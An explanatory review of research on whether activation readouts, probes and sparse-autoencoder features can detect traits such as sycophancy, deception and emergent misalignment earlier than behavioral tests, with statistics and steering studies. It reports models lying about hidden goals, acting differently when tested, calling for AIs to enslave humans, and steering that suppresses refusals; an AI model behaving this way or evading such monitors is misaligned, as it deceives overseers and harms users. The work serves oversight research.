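# Can internal readouts detect a trait before it changes observable behavior?

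## What is compared, and what "before" can mean

A language model can acquire traits during training that nobody intended. A trait is a lasting tendency in how the model behaves, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), deception or malice. Developers usually look for traits with behavioral evaluations, which are tests that score what the model writes or does. Whoever runs a model can also inspect every number it computes while producing an answer. An internal readout is a score that researchers calculate from those numbers and that should rise and fall with the trait.

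The hope is that internal readouts will change while a model's answers still look fine, giving developers time to stop or correct a training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives several reasons not to rely on behavior alone. One is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Whether readouts change before behavior depends on what developers measure and what "before" means.

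### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In two of the mid-sized model families that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the list has about 4,000 entries. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Writing h for the list and ℓ for the layer:

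h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the final list to compute a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Activations are all the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Most readouts use activations from the residual stream, and their accuracy depends a good deal on the layer. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception detectors did no better than chance on the early layers, did best on the middle ones and got slightly worse towards the last.

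A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples.

### Three kinds of readout

**Projection on a trait direction.** The usual way to find a direction for sycophancy is to collect activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and subtract the averages. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the recipe, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors":

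1. Write one instruction that brings the trait out and an opposite one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under each instruction. Twenty questions and five phrasings of the instruction make 100 answers.
3. Have a second model, the judge, score every answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behavior and whether it is coherent. Discard the answers that fail either test.
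4. Average the activations at one layer over the words of each remaining answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract:

v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as subject matter, grammar and chat format. The result should represent sycophancy, plus any other differences between the groups (flattering answers may also be longer or warmer). To measure the trait in a new activation h, researchers compute its projection on the direction v, which is h·v/|v|. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the length of v.

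Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that the average activations are (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a model's average activation before training is (2, 1), its score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If training moves that average to (2.6, 1.8), the score becomes 3. A model's drift is the change in its average activations since before training, so here the drift along the sycophancy direction is 1.

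Nghiem and colleagues built a training monitor on this principle. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at the last prompt token. They projected this average onto seven trait directions to get scores, then subtracted the scores of the original model from before this training. The model generates no text during this procedure, so the scores reflect its state just before it would answer.

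Researchers can also use the same direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, or subtracting one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add c·μ·v/|v|, where μ is the typical size of the model's activations, so c is the size of the added vector relative to μ. If the model flatters more when researchers add v and less when they subtract it, the direction causally influences flattery rather than just correlating with it.

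**A trained probe.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as "deceptive". The commonest form is logistic regression:

P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gets labelled examples by placing the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. It then trains the probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

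Since w is itself a direction, a probe is similar to a projection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares a logistic probe with a "mass-mean" probe, which takes the difference between the two class averages and sets a threshold on the projection. Logistic regression picks the weights that best sort the training examples, so it can filter out noise more freely, but it can also more freely fit quirks of those examples unrelated to deception.

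Probes can detect differences that are not in the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe more elaborate than logistic regression distinguished the lie from the honest answer in most cases.

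**A sparse autoencoder feature.** A projection and a probe both require someone to name the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. As Barez and colleagues give the standard version, training minimises

|h − D(z)|² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

where zᵢ is how strongly dictionary entry i is switched on and D rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises switching entries on, which leaves most of them at zero. Each entry is an SAE feature, and many features turn out to have a recognisable meaning.

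*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activation had risen. The researchers named the feature they found most influential "toxic persona", because the texts that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. Its average activation on a fixed set of prompts can serve as a readout. It is hard to find the right feature among the millions in an SAE, and the researchers had models that were already misaligned to guide their search.

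### How a behavioral evaluation works

A standard behavioral evaluation of a trait has four parts: prompts, sampled answers, a judge and a cutoff. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, uses eight open-ended questions and samples 150 answers to each from a model. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and an alarming one the next. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on coherence and, separately, on alignment, which here means freedom from harmful or malicious content. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence; the coherence cutoff excludes gibberish.

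That yields a rate, and judging the model from it requires a second cutoff. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its scored answers are misaligned. The choice of cutoff matters, because *Position* measured a rate of 5.88% (54 of 918 coherent answers) in a model trained on nothing worse than aesthetic preferences.

Wang and colleagues instead use 44 prompts and a stricter judge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, score eight behaviors separately on 3,202 test items, with two judges and ten answers to each open-ended prompt. They built this larger test because the usual rates change with the questions, the judge and the cutoffs. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A claim that behavior has not changed yet therefore applies only to the evaluation used.

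A readout also needs an alarm threshold. Its lead is how much earlier it crosses that threshold than the evaluation crosses its own, so any lead depends partly on where the researchers set the two thresholds.

### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Many of the experiments use emergent misalignment, because it lets researchers produce a bad trait on demand. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on bad data from a narrow domain. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, whose group reported the effect in February 2025, describes training GPT-4o to answer simple programming requests with insecure code and not to mention the flaw. When asked afterwards for its thoughts on humans and AIs, the model sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and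 training on insecure code that the user had asked for mostly did not either.

Emergent misalignment is inconsistent, both across a model's answers and across models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time, so most of their answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the speed at which models recovered depended largely on the length of the training answers.

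Evans adds that misaligned answers become more frequent gradually during training, so the trait has no natural starting point. In any study, the "onset" is the point where that frequency crosses a cutoff somebody chose.

### Three meanings of "before"

When a paper reports that a readout detects a trait before behavior changes, it may mean any of three things.

"Before" can mean *at a lower dose*, where dose is how much of the trait's cause the researchers apply, such as the steering strength or the share of harmful examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature was already elevated at 5% bad data, where the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But each model was trained separately and measured at the end of its training. The 5%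 model did not go on to become misaligned, so the result is about the feature's sensitivity and doesn't show how far in advance it could warn of misalignment.

"Before" may mean *at an earlier checkpoint* of a single training run, which is the sense that matters to a developer who wants an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this in 24 runs that ended up dangerous, with a checkpoint every ten training steps. In four runs, their monitor fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It fired at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four.

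"Before" can also mean *earlier within one response*. A model writes word by word, so a probe can read the activations behind the first words before the model writes the ones that reveal the trait. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains its probe this way, cutting off the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe gets "The blue whale is the" without the word that would make the sentence true or false. This gives a lead of only a few words, which could help block a bad answer, but the model may already have had the trait for months.

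Evidence for one sense of "before" is not evidence for the others. A readout could detect a trait at a fifth of the dose needed to change behavior and still give no warning during training, if the run passes through that whole range of doses between one checkpoint and the next. A probe that detects lies five words early may be doing so in a model whose lying any ordinary evaluation would have caught. Inferring a lead in training time from a lead in dose assumes that the trait builds up over a run as it does across a series of separately trained models, and this assumption has to be checked on actual runs.

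Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective, because researchers study the finished model, work out which internal quantity mattered and then trace it back through the saved checkpoints. The toxic persona feature was found in a similar way, through models already known to be misaligned. A developer in the middle of a new run has to choose which quantity to track before knowing which one will matter.

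### Representing a trait and acting on it

The existence of a trait direction is almost no evidence that a model has the trait. A model that can write a convincing flatterer in a short story must represent flattery internally, even if it doesn't flatter users itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract usable directions for traits such as "evil" after 0.22% of a model's pretraining, long before it was trained as an assistant. It is more informative to measure how active the direction is on ordinary prompts, compared with its activity on the same prompts before training. This measure can still mislead, because the toxic persona feature also responds when the model merely reads a villain's lines.

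Probes raise a similar problem, because high accuracy shows that information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction as well established. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the information is available but does not affect the model's top choice. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The scores are therefore 0 and −2 when Z is 0, and 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model's top choice is answer 0 in both cases, so it is wrong half the time, but anyone who reads the second score can recover Z perfectly.

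A behavioral test that records only the top answer shows no difference between the two cases. If the test samples answers according to the probabilities those scores imply, answer 1 comes up about 12% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, and a few dozen samples of each begin to show the difference.

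## How small a change each method can detect

A small change in a model can shift its activations slightly on every prompt while altering only one answer in several thousand. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a readout to respond at a lower dose than a behavioral evaluation. A readout produces a number for each prompt, and averaging many of these numbers makes a small shift easier to detect, whereas a behavioral evaluation scores each sampled answer only as yes or no, and at a low dose almost every answer is a no. The mathematics supports this argument, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how crude the behavioral test is.

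### The signal-to-noise ratio of a readout

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, work out how well the best possible detector could notice that someone is steering a model. They take the activation h at one layer and one token. It varies from prompt to prompt, and they treat the variation as a bell curve in many dimensions, with average μ and covariance Σ. The covariance is a table recording how much each entry of h varies and how far any two entries vary together. Steering adds a direction v with strength α:

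h′ = h + αv

For any given false positive rate, the detector that catches the most steering computes the score

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and raises an alarm when s passes a threshold. The ᵀ turns v on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number. Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Without steering, s averages zero. With steering it averages α·vᵀΣ⁻¹v, and in both cases its standard deviation is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

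SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

A ratio of 3 means that steering moves the score by three standard deviations. The ratio is proportional to α, so the readout responds to any nonzero dose, but smaller responses are harder to tell from noise.

A plain projection on v doesn't use Σ and usually does worse than the weighted score. If v is again (3, 4) and the activation's two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the weighted score at α = 1 has a ratio of √(9/9 + 16/1), or about 4.1. The plain projection moves by 5 with a standard deviation of about 2, so its ratio is about 2.5. But the weighted score requires estimating Σ, which has about 8 million distinct numbers for an activation with 4,000 entries, and estimating them well takes a lot of data.

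The ratio also differs between traits. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared 36 behaviors in one Llama 2 model and found that some had much better separation than others between examples with and without the behavior, measured along the line between the two groups' averages. Braun concludes that a single direction sometimes approximates a behavior poorly. In those cases, the formula describes a detector for v that only approximates a detector for the trait.

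The formula predicts a fairly sharp threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector catches about 2% of cases at a ratio of 1, 46% at a ratio of 3 and 97% at a ratio of 5. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector for some concept, such as "London", had entered their activations. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, reported none of the injections at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2, with no false reports on clean prompts. Direction mattered as well as size, since the model almost never reported vectors of the same length that pointed in unrelated directions.

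So there is a threshold, but the results don't closely fit the formula. A bell-curve detector that matched the results at α = 1 and α = 2 would also catch about 29% of injections at α = 0.5 and flag about 10% of clean prompts, and Gemma did neither. The detector was also the model's own verbal report after special training, which is more complicated than a projection. The result makes the theory plausible but doesn't measure how sensitive a sycophancy readout is.

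Averaging over prompts lowers the threshold. If n prompts give independent activations, the covariance of their average is Σ/n, and putting that into the formula gives

SNR(n) = α√(vᵀ(Σ/n)⁻¹v) = √n · α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

With a hundred prompts, a readout can therefore detect a tenth of the dose it could detect with one. Near-copies of the same prompt help less, since their activations vary together. Running the same prompts through the model before and after training cancels much of the variation between prompts. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor does this with 115 fixed prompts. The remaining noise comes from differences in how far training moved each prompt's activation, and it may be much smaller than Σ implies.

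### How many answers it takes to see a rare one

Now suppose that a model gives a bad answer with probability p. The chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one with 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that the exact figure at a rate of 1% is 299 samples. Medical researchers use the rule in reverse for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if n patients take a drug and none has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that side effect's rate is 3/n.

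By this rule, the usual tests for emergent misalignment can miss low rates of it. *An Emergent Mirage* sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions at every checkpoint it tested. If none of those 400 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Likewise, Wang and colleagues reported a misalignment score of zero at 5% bad data, but the true rate may have been above zero and too low for their test to detect.

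Repeated samples from a few questions are not independent either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that 81.7% of prompt–model pairs produced no safety failure in three samples, while a small subset produced most of the failures. If one question in a hundred draws a bad answer half the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is 0.5%. Asking 600 different questions once each would then produce at least one bad answer about 95% of the time. Asking eight questions 75 times each also gives 600 answers, but would produce a bad one only about 8% of the time, because all eight questions are probably harmless.

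### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let a dose of 1 shift the readout by 3 standard deviations on a single prompt, and smaller doses in proportion. At dose d, averaging over n prompts gives z = 3d√n, where z is the shift divided by the noise in the average. Let the probability of a bad answer be logistic in the dose, with a midpoint of 0.5 and a scale of 0.06:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − 0.5)/0.06))

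| Dose | Prompts for the readout to reach z = 3 | Probability of a bad answer | Samples to see one bad answer (95%) | Log-odds of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.00024 | 12,500 | −8.3 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.00055 | 5,400 | −7.5 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.0013 | 2,400 | −6.7 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.015 | 200 | −4.2 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

At a dose of 0.05, the readout needs 400 prompts, since 3 × 0.05 × √400 = 3. An evaluator who waits for a bad answer needs about 5,400 samples, and one who stops at 400 has about a 20% chance of seeing any. The readout has this advantage because the logistic curve is nearly flat at low doses, while the readout rises in a straight line. By the midpoint, the advantage is almost gone.

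### When the advantage is only apparent

The last column of the table gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which also rise in a straight line, from −8.3 to −7.5 over the first 0.05 of dose. The probability itself looks flat at low doses, and sampling hides most of the change there. But a behavioral test can also measure the probabilities from which the model picks its next token, and such a test could detect the change as early as the readout does.

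How many questions it would need depends on how much the log-odds vary between questions. With a standard deviation of 2, the shift of 0.83 reaches z = 3 after about 52 questions, which beats the readout. The two methods break even when the standard deviation is about 5.6. (Variation of this sort would also help the sampling test, since a few questions with unusually high odds would supply most of the bad answers.)

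There is some support for assuming that log-odds change in a straight line. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of, for example, a psychopath, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The log-odds shifted roughly in proportion to steering strength. A model that assumed this relationship, and also included the effect of examples in the prompt, predicted behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98. The pattern held only within a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other language model. Log-odds may also respond differently to the dose of harmful training data than to steering.

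In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve in a simplified model, and they found mostly the same shape in eleven real models. They also note that token probabilities can change while a measure based on sampled text stays almost constant, because the relevant words are still too rare to appear. Their own sampled measure used 12 prompts with 32 completions each. If a concept appeared in none of those 384 completions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% by the 3/n rule.

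Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's probability of drawing out a harmful response, such as completing instructions for making chlorine gas with the word "bleach". For a fixed wording, this takes a single pass through the model. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest values in a small test set and extrapolated it. In 86% of the misuse cases, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts apply to heavier use of one fixed model and don't directly measure the effects of later training, but they show that a test can measure the probability of a bad behavior before any bad answer appears.

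A trait direction can also improve the behavioral test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards sycophancy or hallucination, samples from the steered version and then corrects for the steering, a method called importance sampling. If the steered model gives some bad answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.05% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/200. In those experiments, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where bad answers were rarest. However, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which also samples from an altered model, suggests that the correction may be harder to control for larger models and more complex events.

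Output probabilities are most convenient when the bad answer is a single word. An open question has too many possible bad answers for a tester to add up their probabilities in practice, so the tester must settle for one specific wording, a keyword or repeated sampling. A readout could also have an advantage when a trait doesn't change the output probabilities on the test questions, perhaps because the model recognises the test or because the questions lack the trait's trigger. No number of samples from those questions would then reveal the trait. Whether activations would reveal it has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the signal-to-noise formula.

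### Drift that more prompts cannot remove

Averaging reduces noise that differs from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't remove a shift that all the prompts share. Harmless training can produce such a shift. If a sycophancy direction also picks up warmth, for example, training a model to write friendlier answers could raise the score without making the model more sycophantic.

Suppose that across many harmless training runs the average readout drifts with a standard deviation of τ, in the same units as the noise on a single prompt. Then the ratio becomes

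z = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) / √(1/n + τ²)

However large n gets, z cannot exceed α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)/τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 in the worked example. With 400 prompts, the dose of 0.05 then gives z = 1.3, down from 3 without drift, and even unlimited prompts would raise it only to 1.5. Enough prompts would bring any dose to z = 3 if there were no drift, but with this much drift, no number of prompts is enough for a dose below 0.1. To estimate τ, a developer has to train models on harmless data and measure how far the readout drifts.

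Output probabilities have the same weakness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and compares the log-probabilities of the first output token before and after a change. The method could detect one step of fine-tuning, and on one set of changes it was 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive than a standard test on sampled text. But the fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations between users and GPT-4, so the method detected harmless training. A trait monitor would also need to identify what kind of change had occurred.

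### What a fair comparison must match

The worked example compares two tests with very different false positive rates. The readout uses a threshold of z = 3, which gives a false alarm in about 0.13% of checks, though these add up over a long run with many checkpoints. The evaluation uses the first bad answer as its alarm, but the original model already gives bad answers at a rate of 0.00024, so 5,400 samples would include at least one about 73% of the time. That makes the alarm almost worthless. Showing at z = 3 that the rate has risen takes about 22,000 samples, and each test would still miss the change about half the time. Cutting the miss rate to 5% takes about 960 prompts for the readout and 80,000 sampled answers for the evaluation. Ordinary sampling therefore looks considerably worse when the error rates are matched.

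A readout averaged over hundreds of different prompts should be compared with a behavioral evaluation that uses as many. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found that sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times, at the same cost.

**Compute.** A readout taken at the end of the prompt needs one pass through the model, while a sampled evaluation needs one for every token of the answer and usually a judge as well. The readout can therefore test many more prompts with the same compute, which is a practical advantage even where it is no more sensitive per prompt. Reading the probability of a one-word answer takes about as much compute as the readout. In the log-probability experiment, one test used 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, compared with about 29,000 and 20,000 for the test on sampled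 text.

Comparing a readout with eight stock questions favors the readout, because researchers build the trait direction from examples chosen to bring the trait out and often try several layers. Suppose that in the worked example the evaluator finds a question to which the original model gives good and bad answers equally often. If a dose of 0.05 adds the same 0.83 to the log-odds of a bad answer, the rate of bad answers rises from 50% to 70%, and about 58 samples are enough to reach z = 3, instead of 22,000.

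Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure to provoke harm is then as strong evidence that a model is safe as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response are that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

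Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found such sensitive prompts by sampling 20,000 short prompts three times each, at the lowest randomness setting, and keeping those that gave more than one first token. This left between 105 and 1,182 prompts per model. With five of these prompts and three samples of each, the test reached an AUROC (the chance that it scores a changed model above an unchanged one) of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the next-best test on sampled text at the same cost. These prompts detect any change, so a test specifically for sycophancy would need prompts that produce near-ties between a flattering answer and an honest one. The prompts found for one model also barely carried over to another, so an evaluator would have to repeat the search for each new model, just as researchers have to extract a new trait direction.

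## Steering experiments that turn a trait up inside the model

Steering lets researchers control exactly how strongly they push a model toward a trait. They add a trait direction to the model's activations at increasing strengths and give it the same prompts each time. The direction can be a persona vector, a probe's weights or an SAE feature, such as the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues used. A complete experiment would record the readout, a judge's score for the behavior and the coherence of the text at every strength. Coherence matters because strong steering makes a model's text incoherent, and incoherent text can look like the trait or its absence. The results would show whether the readout rises at a lower steering strength than the behavior score does, and by how much.

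Many steering studies record only behavior and coherence. Some add an internal readout but measure it along the direction they inject, so it would rise in any model.

### How behavior changes with dose

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, while it worked as an agent. It could search the web, run code, read and write files or ask the user for help. The five traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. Yap ran 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions, 1,800 runs in all, and counted tool calls instead of using a judge. The share of runs without a single tool call served as a rough sign of incoherence. These are the averages per task for two of the traits:

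| Strength | Autonomy: requests for help | Autonomy: other tool calls | Autonomy: runs with no call | Tool use: requests for help | Tool use: other tool calls | Tool use: runs with no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
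| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – | – |

As steering along the autonomy direction increased, the model acted on its own more and more up to a strength of 2 or 3, but at 5 it made no tool calls. Deference followed a similar curve and collapsed at 3. Yap's autonomy score gives the maximum score to any run without a request for help, so it would rate a collapsed model as perfectly autonomous. That may be why the persistence and risk directions seem to raise autonomy more than the autonomy direction does (by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.94).

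Steering along the tool-use direction first raised the share of runs without a tool call from 38% to 58%. At a strength of 3, the share dropped to 26% and the model began searching the web compulsively. Yap describes this as a phase transition, but the average number of tool calls other than requests for help rose with each increase in strength. The standardized effect, which divides the change in the average by the standard deviation, fell from 0.63 to 0.39 between strengths 2 and 3 because the runs varied much more. The same data can therefore show a dip, a steady rise or a decline, depending on the measure.

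**Pure suppression.** The persistence and risk directions reduced requests for help without putting any other action in their place.

How well a probe predicted a trait did not determine which shape appeared. Yap trained probes for tool use and risk on the same layer, and they explained almost the same share of the variation in their labels (79.2% and 79.5%), but only steering along the tool-use direction redirected the model's actions. A monitor could still use a direction that doesn't drive the behavior if the readout along it rises with the behavior during training, but steering can't establish that it does.

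Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, from writing in capital letters to manipulation and imitating Marie Curie. They raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Trait expression typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the easiest behaviors to strengthen. For most behaviors, the trait score declined overall across this range, so many of the coefficients tested were already past the peak. Testing whether internal readouts give early warning requires coefficients well below the peak, where behavior has barely begun to change.

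Bas and Novak also checked whether behaviors with widely separated positive and negative examples were easier to steer. Across the 50 behaviors, separation had almost no correlation with the judged trait score (r = −0.045). With so few behaviors, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong relationship but not a modest one. They describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in the examples' trait scores, so it is unclear which they correlated. They also measured success by the final trait score, which includes any of the trait the model showed without steering.

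Braun found the opposite on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering worked more reliably where the two groups of activations lay further apart along the steering direction. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Braun used a discriminability index, which divides the distance between the groups by their spread, rather than raw distance. Braun's task was also easier, since the model only had to choose between two given answers.

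### The dose needed and the maximum effect

Researchers often summarize a dose-response curve by its slope, or compare two settings by the ratio of the effects at one dose. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argues that a number of this kind mixes up how much steering a model needs with how far steering can take it. Pharmacologists describe the first by the EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect. The simplest curve with both quantities is

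E(d) = Emax · d/(EC50 + d)

where d is the dose and Emax the maximum effect. Its slope at zero is Emax/EC50, so different curves can start out alike. Suppose that one trait has a maximum effect of 80 points and an EC50 of 4, and another has a maximum of 20 points and an EC50 of 1. Both curves start with a slope of 20. At a dose of 0.1, both effects are about 2 points, but at a dose of 4 they are 40 and 16.

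Pinto measured how the effect of steering changed with dose in six models, both in ordinary chat and when the models worked as agents. Some of the runs suppressed refusals. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, the agent setting strengthened the effect at one dose and weakened it at another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 across doses, so a researcher who tested only one dose could have reached either conclusion.

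The fitted maximum effects were nearly equal in the two settings, but Llama's EC50 was about 21% higher as an agent than in chat, and Gemma 3 12B's was about 38% lower. The Llama result is less certain because its interval just includes zero under a stricter rule about which doses to fit. A readout's lead over behavior, measured in dose, can therefore differ between settings. If the readout crossed its threshold at the same dose in both, its lead over Gemma's behavior would be shorter in the agent setting, where behavior changes at a lower dose.

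Pinto's results for OLMo 2 7B show how loss of coherence can produce a false result. When the model acted as an agent, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to almost zero at 43, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent at the first dose and 1% at the second. The fitted curve put the midpoint between these doses, which implied that the agent needed 20.4 units more steering than the chat model. Measured by the dose at which the effect first reached 0.5, it needed 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded this case. In nine of the ten curves behind the accepted comparisons, the midpoint was clearly below the dose at which half the coherence was lost, so behavior can change well before the text breaks down.

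Pinto draws on proofs by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that help explain why there is a usable range of doses. In their simplified model, small doses increase the error in predicting text roughly in proportion to the square of the dose. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the added error to about a quarter, but only halves an effect that grows linearly. At very high doses, the normalization step inside a model pushes its output scores towards values that no longer depend on the prompt. Low doses are therefore the best place to look for a readout that changes before behavior does, but the theory describes what the model writes and doesn't establish that a readout would respond sooner.

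### Studies that record a readout as well

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used games in which behavior is easy to score. In the lottery game, Llama 3.3 70B chooses between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger or smaller prize. The researchers varied the prize to find the switching point, where the model chose the gamble half the time. They then trained a probe on the model's choices, labeled "risky" or "safe", and steered the model along the probe's direction. Steering let them set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

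In the lottery, the average probe score fell as steering made the model more cautious, and risky choices scored higher than safe ones at every setting.

In the ultimatum game, the model accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens. Accepted offers scored higher than rejected ones, as expected, but the average score rose as steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A higher threshold means fewer acceptances, so the average should have fallen according to the probe's labels. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as tracking the intended direction in both games.

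Even the lottery result provides little evidence about the probe's sensitivity. The researchers trained the probe on the same kind of choices it later scored, and they steered the model with the probe's own direction. They computed the score after steering by running the prompt and the model's response through the model again. If steering was still on during that second pass, it raised the score directly; if it was off, the probe was scoring text that already contained the choice.

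In another, more informative part of the study, the researchers steered with SAE features for risk-taking and listed the ten most active features. The feature they had boosted went to the top of the list, where it had not been before. Writing a liking for risk into the prompt instead changed behavior more. The model began to gamble at a prize of 20 tokens, compared with a little over 50 under SAE steering and about 125 normally. Yet the list of top features stayed closer to the normal one. A top-ten list is a crude readout, but this one changed clearly when a feature was boosted and much less when the prompt caused a larger change in behavior.

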